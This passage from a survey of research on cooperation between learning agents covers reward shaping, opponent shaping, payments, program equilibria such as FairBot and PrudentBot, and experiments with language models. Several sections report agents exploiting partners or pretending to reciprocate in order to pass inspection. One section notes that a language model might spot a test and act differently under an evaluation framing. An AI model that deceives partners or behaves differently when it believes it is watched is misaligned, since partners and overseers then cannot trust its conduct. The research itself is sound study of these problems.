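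Researchers did most of this work between 2017 and 2024, with small neural networks that learned simple games from scratch. Many of today's agents are language models, which have already learned much about human behaviour from text. The older experiments are therefore better evidence about what each kind of reward does than about how current agents behave.

### Counting what others get

The simplest change is to add the other agents' rewards to each agent's own. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) describe earlier work that trained every agent on the sum of all agents' rewards, which amounts to a concern weight of one. This works well in a stag hunt, where two players each get 2 if they hunt together, a player who forages gets 1, and a player who hunts alone gets −6. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks its partner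 will hunt with a probability above 7/8. For a player that maximises the sum, the threshold falls to 7/16. If that player hunts, a selfish partner has no reason to take advantage of it, since the partner also gets more by hunting.

In the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, an agent trained to maximize the sum of both players' payoffs learns to help everyone, and a selfish partner learns not to help.

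*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests this in a game called Cleanup. An agent earns 1 for each apple it picks, but apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, which earns nothing. Four selfish agents, each trained on its own reward, earned almost nothing. Four agents trained on the group's total reward earned a lot in total, although two of them got all the apples. Kong and colleagues then put one agent trained on the group's total with three selfish ones. After 30,000 games of training, it did all the cleaning and earned nothing, while the others picked the apples.

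This barely counts as exploitation in the sense used here, because the agent would also have earned almost nothing if it had refused to clean. If cleaning had used up any of the agent's resources, it would have ended with a loss.

Other researchers have trained agents to dislike inequality, following Fehr and Schmidt. An agent that dislikes falling behind can partly protect itself by stopping cleaning when nobody else cleans, but then no apples grow. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, object that agents with either kind of reward may do less harm themselves but cannot change how selfish agents behave. Both kinds of reward also require an agent to know what the others earn, which competitors are unlikely to share.

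### Matching a partner's niceness

A developer can instead reward an agent for treating its partner as well as the partner treats it. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents they called imitators with a reward of roughly this form:

$$r_i = \pi_i - k\,(N_i - N_j)^2$$

Here $N_i$ measures how nice the agent has recently been to its partner, $N_j$ measures how nice the partner has been, and $k$ sets how heavily a mismatch is penalized. Suppose that in the donation game helping scores 1 for niceness and refusing scores 0. If the partner has just helped, the agent loses 1 by helping and $k$ by refusing, so it learns to help if $k$ is above 1. If the partner has refused, the agent does better by refusing too. With $k$ above 1, it therefore ends up playing tit-for-tat.

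Longer games have no obvious score for niceness. In some runs, Eccles and colleagues wrote one by hand, such as the amount of waste a player had cleared. In others, the imitator learned a score by estimating how much each of its partner's actions raised or lowered the imitator's own expected reward. It then applied the same estimates to its own actions, so the method works only if both players have the same options and payoffs. In Coins, where taking a coin of the partner's colour harms the partner, the learned score was −0.35 for taking such a coin and about zero for everything else.

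Selfish learners became more cooperative when they trained with imitators. In Coins, a selfish learner and an imitator earned more than two selfish learners, but they didn't reach the near-perfect cooperation of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent. Eccles and colleagues think the tit-for-tat agent did better because it switches sharply between two policies, so its partner can easily learn how it responds to defection. In Cleanup, a selfish learner with four imitators learned to clear the river from time to time, and the imitators followed it.

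The selfish learner cooperated only because of the imitators. When Eccles and colleagues trained several selfish learners together without imitators, the learners soon cleaned less and the group's reward fell. The experiments also placed a single selfish learner among several imitators, whose combined response strongly influenced it. One imitator among four selfish learners might have had much less influence.

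### Reciprocity from uncertain loyalties

An agent can also learn to reciprocate without any reward for doing so. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) kept changing how much agents cared about each other during training and gave them only unreliable information about it.

At the start of each game, the training program divides the agents into random groups. Within a group, each agent's reward is a random mixture of its own payoff and the payoffs of the others. With two agents in a group, the reward is

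$$r_i = (1-m)\,\pi_i + m\,\pi_j,$$

which is equivalent to a concern weight of $m/(1-m)$. Baker's payoffs are those of a donation game with $b = 4$ and $c = 2$, so an agent gains by helping in a single round if $m$ is above one third. But each agent sees the mixtures only with random errors, and some agents get more accurate information than others.

An agent in this position often can't tell whether it is playing with a friend or a rival. Baker hypothesized that it would have to judge by how cooperative the other agent was, and would learn to reciprocate.

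For the test, Baker removed the shared rewards and the errors, so the agents were playing the ordinary selfish game. They cooperated with copies of themselves and refused more often against a partner that always refused than against one that always helped. Agents trained selfishly refused every time. Uncertainty mattered a good deal, as reciprocity never emerged when grouped agents shared their rewards equally and knew it. It also failed to emerge when both agents saw the same errors, since neither could then learn anything from the other.

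In a three-player version, agents that had only watched a partner play with someone else refused more often if that partner was a defector. They had learned, imperfectly, to track reputations without a judge. When an agent had first played with a cooperative partner and then met both that partner and a defector, it cooperated up to 60% more with the cooperative partner in the best runs, and less reliably in others.

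Baker also tried a survival game with enough food for only two of three agents. Two agents tended to team up, and in some settings the third accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in a game. Training can therefore produce exclusion along with loyalty. Training was also slow, taking about 3.8 million games for every 1,000 rounds in this environment.

Because Baker tested reciprocity against partners with fixed behaviour, it isn't clear how these agents would do against a selfish learner that adapts to them.

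### Checking how a partner learns

An agent may keep learning after release, which makes it harder to judge. If it refuses to help, it may be learning to be selfish, or it may be a cooperative learner that is still trying things out. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) designed "learning tit-for-tat" for this situation. It cooperates with partners that are learning to cooperate and punishes those that are not.

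The agent learns two policies as it plays. The cooperative policy maximises the sum of both rewards, and the punishing policy minimises the partner's reward, which is harsher than playing selfishly. The agent also keeps two models of its partner. One describes a partner that is learning to maximise the sum and makes fewer random moves over time. The other is fitted to whatever the partner does. After each game, the agent compares how well the two models predicted the partner's recent moves. If the second was clearly better, the partner probably isn't learning to cooperate, and the agent punishes it for one game. It announces the punishment so that a partner of the same kind won't take it for a defection.

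In the experiments, "clearly" meant that the second model won in at least 95% of random resamplings of the recent moves. A higher cutoff leads to fewer false accusations but leaves more room to cheat. Clifton and Riché built an agent that tries to exploit this by running the same test on its own behaviour and acting selfishly whenever it expects to pass. In both the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins, it ended up cooperating, apparently because it came to expect punishment whenever it defected. Few designs in this field have faced an opponent that knows their rule. But this opponent considered only its immediate reward, and one that planned ahead might do better.

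A developer will adopt such an algorithm only if they can't gain by switching to another. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019) proved in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* that if one side uses their algorithm, which converges to tit-for-tat in repeated symmetric games, the other side can't gain by using anything else. For games in general, both developers also have to agree on what counts as cooperation, as they would with Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent.

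### Shaping how a partner learns

A more ambitious approach is opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence what its partner learns. The donation game shows why this can produce reciprocity.

Suppose the partner helps with probability $y$ in each round. The agent helps with probability $g$ after a refusal and $g + s$ after help, so $s$ measures how strongly it reciprocates. In the long run, the payoffs per round are

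$$\pi_{\text{agent}} = 3y - (g + sy), \qquad \pi_{\text{partner}} = 3(g + sy) - y.$$

The partner's payoff changes at the rate $3s - 1$ as it helps more often. A partner that learns in small steps therefore becomes more helpful if $s$ is above one third, the same $c/b$ threshold as for generous tit-for-tat. But an ordinary selfish agent treats $y$ as fixed. Raising $s$ then changes its payoff at the rate $-y$, so it gradually stops reciprocating, and the partner learns to stop helping. Two selfish learners can thus end up refusing to help each other even if both begin by reciprocating.

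LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", was the first well-known method for avoiding this. In the version that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, the agent calculates its payoff as it will be after the partner's next learning step. If the partner's step size is $\eta$, the agent replaces $y$ with $y + \eta(3s - 1)$. Raising $s$ now changes its payoff at the rate

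$$-y + \eta(10 - 6s).$$

With $y = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this is positive for every $s$ below 0.83. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate strongly enough to make its partner more helpful, even though it values only its own payoff.

LOLA relies on information about how its partner learns. Zhou and colleagues point out that it had been shown to work well only with full access to the partner's policy or to the mathematics of the partner's learning steps, and that it did much worse when it had to estimate the policy from the partner's moves. MFOS, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't need this access. It treats a partner's whole course of training as one long game and learns by trial and error how to influence that training. This requires playing against the same partner many times, with the partner reset to its starting point each time. A developer could do this with a copy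 of a public model but probably not with a competitor's private one.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, corrected an error in how MFOS assigns credit. A learning partner usually plays a batch of games, say 100, before it updates its policy. The agent's actions in one game have only about a hundredth of the influence on that update, but the updated policy then affects all 100 games in the next batch. MFOS gives the current game too much weight relative to later ones, so it tends to miss the benefit of shaping. The corrected method weights both properly. It also uses a single network whose memory spans many consecutive games, so it can detect how its partner is changing without information about how the partner learns.

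Meulemans and colleagues report that agents trained this way cooperated in standard social dilemmas and in a harder game where cooperating takes a long series of coordinated moves. Their method improves on LOLA because it can do more without inside information about the partner. But like LOLA, it trains an agent to steer its partner's learning to the agent's own advantage, and cooperating isn't always the best way to do that.

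### Shapers that take most of the gain

In the formulas above, the partner learns to help as long as $s$ is above one third, so the agent has no reason to offer more than that. If the agent sets $g = 0$ and $s$ just above one third, its partner learns to help in every round, while the agent helps in only about a third of them. The agent earns nearly 2.67 per round and the partner barely more than 0. This is a harsher version of the extortion described earlier.

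Zhou and colleagues found something close to this limit when they tested several learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Adding 2 to every payoff turns their game into a donation game with $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, where each player gets 0 under mutual refusal and 1 under full cooperation. "Naive" learners are selfish and treat their partner as fixed.

| First learner and second learner | First learner's payoff | Second learner's payoff |
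|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA and naive | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| MFOS and naive | 1.35 | 0.12 |
| Reciprocator and naive | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| MFOS and Reciprocator | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Reciprocator and Reciprocator | 0.94 | 0.94 |

For this game, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.5 for the shaper and 0 for its partner. MFOS scored 1.35 and the naive learner scored 0.12, slightly better than it would have done with another naive learner. Meulemans and colleagues note that adding a learning-aware agent to a group of naive ones often improves everyone's results, which can be true even when the shaper gets nearly all of the improvement.

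The Reciprocator is Zhou and colleagues' own design. It learns by ordinary trial and error but gets an extra reward for answering its partner's influence in kind. The influence of an action is the difference it makes to the other agent's expected reward, compared with what the acting agent would usually do. The Reciprocator keeps a running balance $B$, and its extra reward is the balance so far multiplied by its own influence on the partner:

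$$B_t = B_{t-1} + V_{j \to i} - V_{i \to j}, \qquad \text{extra reward}_t = B_{t-1} \times V_{i \to j}$$

In a donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, suppose each side usually helps half the time. Counting only the current round, helping has an influence of +1.5 and refusing −1.5. If the Reciprocator helps and its partner refuses, the balance becomes −3. In the next round, the Reciprocator gets an extra 4.5 for refusing and loses 4.5 for helping, so it learns to refuse. If it refuses and the partner helps in that round, the balance returns to zero.

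Against MFOS, the Reciprocator scored 0.94, while the naive learner scored only 0.12. MFOS finished only slightly ahead of the Reciprocator, even though it had observed thousands of training runs against its opponents. The naive learner also did far better with a Reciprocator than with either shaper. In Coins, a more complex game, Reciprocators got naive learners to pick up mostly coins of their own colour, whereas MFOS beat naive learners mainly by reaching the coins first.

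The evidence that Reciprocators resist strong shapers comes only from the prisoner's dilemma. Zhou and colleagues didn't test them against MFOS in Coins because training MFOS against such a slow-learning opponent would have taken too much computation. In both games, the agents could see everything that happened, including each other's rewards.

The Reciprocator measures a partner's influence against what that partner usually does, so a partner that always helps eventually has no measured influence. The Reciprocator then gets little extra reward for returning the help and starts to defect. For this reason, its cooperation with a naive learner rose and fell in cycles in longer simulations. The Bayesian Reciprocator of 2025 doesn't have this problem with partners it takes to be conditional altruists.

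### When agents can pay each other

Agents that can transfer rewards have another way to encourage cooperation. Kong and colleagues designed an agent called LASE that gives each partner a share of its own reward, depending on how much better the partner treated it than it expected:

$$\text{share} = \frac{Q_{\text{actual}} - Q_{\text{expected}}}{(n-1)(Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{worst}})}$$

Each $Q$ is an estimate of the agent's own future reward. $Q_{\text{actual}}$ is based on what the partner did, $Q_{\text{expected}}$ on what the agent predicted the partner would do, and the other two on the best and worst things the partner could have done for the agent. $n$ is the number of agents. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing.

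Suppose two agents help each other in the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, so each has a payoff of 2. If one agent thought its partner had a 50% chance of helping, the share it passes on is one half. This gives the partner 1, which is what the partner gave up by helping. If the agent was 90% sure that its partner would help, the share is one tenth. As with the Reciprocator, a reliable partner gets less than one whose help was unexpected.

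LASE does protect itself from selfish partners. In Cleanup with three scripted partners, it gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that never did. Kong and colleagues also put LASE among three selfish learners, as they had with the agent trained on the group's total reward. That agent had done all the cleaning itself, whereas LASE's gifts led one of the selfish learners to clean, so LASE could pick apples with the other two. The group earned about as much in both cases.

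Payments also create new opportunities for exploitation. The master's thesis *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) studied agents that learn how much to pay each other. In one game, an agent can leave a room and earn 1.1, but only while a second agent holds down a lever and loses 1 for doing so. Without payments, both stay where they are and get 0. With payments, the first agent paid the second to hold down the lever, then stopped paying once the second had learned to do it. The second agent kept holding it down unpaid and ended up with a negative reward. Its behaviour had settled by then, so it may have been trying alternatives too rarely to discover that it would do better by stopping.

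Chelărescu then let agents reject payments, hoping that payers would learn to offer enough. This ended both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents went back to getting 0. Any payment between 1 and 1.1 would have left neither side worse off, but that is a narrow range for two agents to find by trial and error.

The party that pays can lose as well. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, the apple picker paid the cleaner so much that the picker ended with −60 and the cleaner with +100. Selfish learners without payments got about +5 each. Whenever the picker tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cleaning. The option to reject payments does not help an agent that pays too much. LASE avoids this particular loss because it gives away only a share of what it has earned. These results come from one learning algorithm in two games, so they show that such exploitation can happen but not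 how common it is.

There is a more general reason payments may not last. Wang and colleagues prove that in a game played only once, paying leaves the payer with less whatever the others do, so no agent pays at equilibrium. Payments can still help agents while they are learning. In the stag hunt, gifts early in training make hunting less risky, and once both agents hunt, neither has a reason to stop when the gifts do. But in the donation game, a partner that helped only to get the gifts has no reason to continue without them. Repeated play allows a better arrangement, in which one agent cooperates only as long as it gets paid. The worker at the lever could have behaved this way but had never learned to.

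## Checking a partner's commitments before acting

Tit-for-tat, reputation and trained reciprocity all depend on a history of play, which two agents that meet only once don't have. But because the agents are software, a developer can show a partner the program that will make its agent's decision, and the partner can work out in advance how the agent will treat it.

### Programs that read each other

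In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move. Two programs form a "program equilibrium" if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the idea to the 1980s and call its simplest solution CliqueBot. This program helps if its partner's code is an exact copy of its own and refuses otherwise. In the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets no help, and so gets at most 0. Mutual help is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

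CliqueBot is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would stop the two from cooperating. Developers who work separately would have to agree on the program's exact text beforehand.

Programs of this kind can also enforce lopsided deals. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program games, gives an example in *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. One program always helps, the other helps 60% of the time, and each refuses to help if the other's code isn't the expected code. In the donation game, the first player gets 0.8 and the second gets 2.4. The first player has no reason to back out, since it would then get 0. Readable commitments therefore make cooperation possible but don't determine how the gains are divided.

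### Proving that a partner will help

A more flexible program might run its partner's code to see what the partner does, then copy that action. But if the partner works the same way, each simulation starts another one inside it, and neither program ever decides.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its partner will help it. FairBot helps if it finds one and refuses otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never helps a partner that refuses.

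It's less obvious what happens when FairBot meets FairBot, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Both helping and both refusing seem consistent. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

1. Let $P$ be the statement "FairBot helps FairBot".
2. If a proof of $P$ exists, FairBot will find it and help, which makes $P$ true. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, this follows directly from the program's definition, so the proof system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true".
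3. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof of $P$ therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both help.

The outcome depends on whether a program searches for a proof that its partner will help or a proof that its partner will refuse. Oesterheld notes that the argument works equally well with "help" and "refuse" swapped, so a program that refuses if it can prove its partner refuses, and helps otherwise, will refuse to help its own copy.

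FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different proof system. A real program can't search forever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds if each program only searches for proofs up to a certain length, as long as both limits are high enough, even if they differ.

### A program that exploits unconditional cooperators

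FairBot helps an unconditional cooperator because it can easily prove that such a partner will help. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which helps only if it can prove that its partner will help it and that its partner will refuse to help a program that always refuses.

The table shows what the program on the left gets from each partner in the donation game.

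| Program | Always helps | Always refuses | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Always refuses | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has to check how its partner treats a third party. A program that checks only how its partner treats it can't distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator, because both provably help it. Barasz and colleagues prove that any such program that helps FairBot must also help unconditional cooperators.

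The second check also needs a slightly stronger proof system. Proving that another PrudentBot refuses a constant defector requires showing that it will never find a proof that the defector helps. This holds only if the basic system is free of contradictions, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system can't prove that about itself. PrudentBot therefore adds it as an assumption for the second check. Without this assumption, PrudentBot would refuse to help its own copies.

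The last two rows of the table differ only in the payoff against an unconditional cooperator, where PrudentBot gets 3 and FairBot gets 2. When PrudentBot gets 3, the cooperator gets −1, so PrudentBot has exploited the kind of agent that reciprocity checks are supposed to protect.

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot by warning against anthropomorphism. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. It therefore formally counts as an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody thinks they owe it the favour of spreading it in return.

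That seems right for viruses, but an AI agent that helps everyone may be acting for a person who bears the loss. PrudentBot is also no safer than FairBot, since neither ever helps a partner that refuses. Whether to take the extra unit depends on what the program's designer values. An agent with a concern weight above one third, the usual threshold, should return the help. Barasz and colleagues similarly acknowledge in a footnote that enough concern for the virus would change the payoffs so that the game was no longer a social dilemma.

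Unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of FairBots, as they can into one that plays tit-for-tat. PrudentBot benefits the population as a whole by preventing this drift, because it makes unconditional help unprofitable.

Even a selfish agent may have a reason not to exploit a program that seems to help everyone. Oesterheld imagines a developer who chooses at random from a list of programs. The first always helps, the second helps only those that help the first, the third helps only those that help the second, and so on. An agent that won't help the first program saves 1 point when it meets that program but loses 3 when it meets the second. It therefore does better by helping the first program if the developer chooses the second more than a third as often as the first.

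### Copying a simulated partner

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to make simulation work without any proofs. His program does the following:

1. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it helps without looking at its partner's code.
2. Otherwise, it runs the partner's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has a chance $\varepsilon$ of ending in step 1, so the chain stops with probability 1, after an average of $1/\varepsilon$ programs. The last program helps, and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so the original program helps too. Two such programs therefore always help each other.

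Suppose now that the partner is some other program, which helps with probability $q$ when it reads this code. The agent helps with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q$, and its average payoff in the donation game is

$$3q - \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)q = -\varepsilon + (2+\varepsilon)q.$$

This is lowest when the partner never helps, so no partner can make the agent lose more than $\varepsilon$ on average.

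| Value of ε | Average number of programs run | Average loss to a constant defector | Defector's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A partner's payoff is $3\varepsilon + (2-3\varepsilon)q$, so it gains by helping more as long as $\varepsilon$ is below two thirds. Generous tit-for-tat has the same limit on how often it can forgive. Oesterheld describes his program as a version of tit-for-tat for a single encounter, where helping blindly replaces the first round and copying the simulation replaces later ones. He also shows how to convert other repeated-game strategies that react only to the partner's last move. The resulting program is exactly as exploitable as the original strategy.

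Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld for the podcast, objects that the back-and-forth is wasteful when $\varepsilon$ is small. Oesterheld agrees but says a program could recognise this pattern in its partner's code and skip most of the steps.

The simulating program also cooperates with programs that use proofs, a case that *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) covers. Suppose its partner helps if it can prove "if I help, the other program helps". The simulating program either helps unconditionally or copies its partner, so the statement is true and the partner can easily prove it. The partner therefore helps, and so does the simulating program.

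Like FairBot, the simulating program helps unconditional cooperators. Filan finds this sad, but Oesterheld says it isn't obvious how bad this is and thinks it would be hard to fix.

### Commitments when agents have private information

In all these games, each side knows what the other stands to gain. Real agents often have private information, such as a reserve price or a security flaw, and agreements can fail because neither side will reveal it.

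*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with an example from research on war. One country offers to split a territory, and a second country either accepts or fights. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong. The second country also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors checking the army's strength would learn which one.

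Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. The second country wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it expects 0.6 or 0.2 from fighting. If the first country thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the second is strong, it does best by offering 0.2 and accepting that a strong opponent will fight. But if it knew the second country was strong, it could offer 0.7, which would leave both sides 0.1 better off than a war.

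The strong country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but the inspection would also show the first country where to attack. If the strong country would lose 0.3 from that attack, it is better off fighting than letting them in. It would admit inspectors only if the first country were already committed to making a fair offer and not attacking the weak point.

Di Giovanni and Clifton give agents devices that make this kind of commitment. Each device reads the other agents' devices and uses them to determine how its own agent acts and with whom it shares its private information. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that an outcome can be an equilibrium if every agent, whatever its private information, expects a payoff at least as high as it could get if all the others joined in punishing it. Devices that detect a deviation punish the agent responsible and don't share their agents' information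 with it.

This result requires agents to be able to read each other's commitments and prove what they disclose, so that none can lie about its own situation. They must also be able to tell some partners everything and others nothing, and the proof assumes that they share a source of random numbers. Even then, the theorem shows only that good outcomes are possible, since many worse outcomes also meet its conditions.

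The devices in the theorem recognise each other by identity, which makes them as fragile as CliqueBot. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore also extend Oesterheld's simulating program to agents with private information and to groups of more than two. No player can gain more than a small amount by switching to a different program.

### When a partner may be pretending

Suppose a selfish agent faces partners that help only those who pass an inspection. If it changed its goals, or its developer changed its program, so that it returned help, it would get 2 per encounter instead of 0. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to become a reciprocator. But it would get 3 if it only pretended to change and its partner believed it.

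If an inspection catches a pretender with probability $d$, and a pretender that gets caught gets nothing, then pretending is worth less than really changing when

$$b(1-d) < b - c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d > \frac{c}{b}.$$

With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, inspections only need to catch one pretender in three to make honesty the better strategy. If the help is worth little more than it takes to provide, though, they need to catch nearly every pretender.

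The calculation assumes that the agent can't change again after it passes inspection. An agent that can rewrite its goals to win trust can also rewrite them afterward. A partner therefore needs to know that the program it inspected is the one that will act.

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, study how the ability to deceive evolves along with preferences. Each agent in their model has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce its payoff. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about the deceiver's plans. Otherwise, both agents see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

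They find that in nearly all games, only outcomes with the highest possible total payoff can be stable. If agents can gain by deviating from such an outcome, it is stable only if that gain is smaller than the "effective cost of deception". This is the smallest value obtained by dividing each level's cost by the probability that an agent of that level deceives a partner at the lowest level.

In the donation game, an agent gains 1 by refusing a partner that helps. Suppose one level of sophistication costs 0.6 and deceives simple partners half the time. The effective cost is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2, which exceeds the gain, so mutual help is stable. If the cost falls to 0.4, the effective cost is 0.8 and deceivers can invade. Mutual refusal is also unstable because it is inefficient, so the population doesn't settle.

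The argument that mutual refusal is unstable assumes that agents of the same level can always read each other, which lets a few newcomers succeed with a secret handshake. Heller and Mohlin discuss weaker versions of this assumption in an extension. Deception could be very easy for AI agents. A developer can copy a trustworthy agent's published instructions with very little effort, so most of the protection would have to come from inspections that are hard to fool.

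### Inspecting a neural network

A developer can publish a language model's code and weights, but none of the billions of numbers is labelled as a concern weight. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* says that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do, and proposes simulating the partner instead.

An agent can simulate a partner's network without understanding it, but it needs a working copy, which a competitor probably won't provide. The simulated encounter also has to look exactly like the real one. It does in a program game, because the partner's program receives the same input both times. A language model, however, might detect signs of a test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's generosity changed when experimenters described its task as a repeated evaluation.

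Inspection can fail even for short programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three ignored the code and played at random. Oesterheld recalls another early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

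Partial information about a partner can still help. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that receive only a probability distribution over the programs they might be facing. An agent might know, for example, only that its partner belongs to a certain family of models. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both how much cooperation was possible in equilibrium and how much emerged when more successful programs spread.

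### Language models that submit readable strategies

Language models can now read and write programs, so researchers have begun to test program games in practice. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first checked whether models understand other agents' strategies. They showed the models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

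The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that made random choices. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But nobody had written the strategies to mislead a reader, so the scores don't measure how well a model would spot a program designed to look cooperative when it isn't.

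Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, and could read its opponent's code as it played. The agents then saw the results and their opponent's code and wrote new programs, ten times in all. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped.

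All three kinds did best against cooperative agents, which suffered some exploitation, though only a moderate amount. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the others did, and only they made much use of misleading code, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. (GPT-4o classified the tactics, so these categories rely on another model's judgement.)

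The programs read their opponent's code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards, when the agents had seen how their opponents behaved and relied on that instead. In the prisoner's dilemma the programs became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat. Most of the experiment therefore tests reciprocity based on conduct rather than on reading code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which kind of agent would spread. In the Coin Game, the simple payoff maximisers took over from any starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

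Glass replaced code with plain language. In his game, one player has 60 units and either splits them equally with another player or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short document that everyone can read, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, applies it to each recipient. Every strategy is paired with every other in both roles. Payoffs are logarithmic, so a player gives up 0.68 by sharing and the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much. The table gives the scores for five of the nine strategies.

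| Strategy | When it shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but doesn't share with takers | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

The other four, all conditional, scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Generous did better than Selfish, but several strategies did at least as well as Generous against every opponent and better against some. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with the original decisions at least 96% of the time when Glass had them apply the same documents.

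These results probably overstate how safe it is to rely on readable strategies. The language model carries out each document as written, so a strategy's behaviour can't differ from its text. The model also had to choose an outcome when two Mirrors met, since "share if the other would share" is consistent with both sharing and both taking. FairBot's proofs lead to cooperation in this kind of case, but here the outcome depended on the model's tendency to share.

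Mirror behaves much like FairBot, and Cooperation coalition, like PrudentBot, takes from unconditional cooperators. Chivalry spares them and takes from anyone who would take from them. A player that takes from unconditional cooperators gains 0.68 for each one it meets but loses 3.43 for each Chivalry player, so it gains overall only if unconditional cooperators outnumber Chivalry players by more than five to one.

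Glass calculated which strategies would become common if higher-scoring strategies had a strong advantage. About 80% of starting populations ended up divided equally among Mirror, Cooperation coalition and another conditional strategy, with almost no unconditional cooperators left. In the remaining 20%, which usually began with more Chivalry than Cooperation coalition, Chivalry survived and unconditional cooperators made up about 17% of the final population.

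## What concern for the other side does in bargaining

Agents that can read each other's programs can commit to a deal, but many deals could hold once both have committed. How much each agent cares about the other affects which deal they reach.

### An agent that cares gets less

The standard way to predict a deal is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. The solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility over their disagreement points. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the properties the solution is based on. No other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The solution treats the two sides alike and stays the same if one side's utility is rescaled.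 Its ranking of two deals doesn't depend on what other deals are available.

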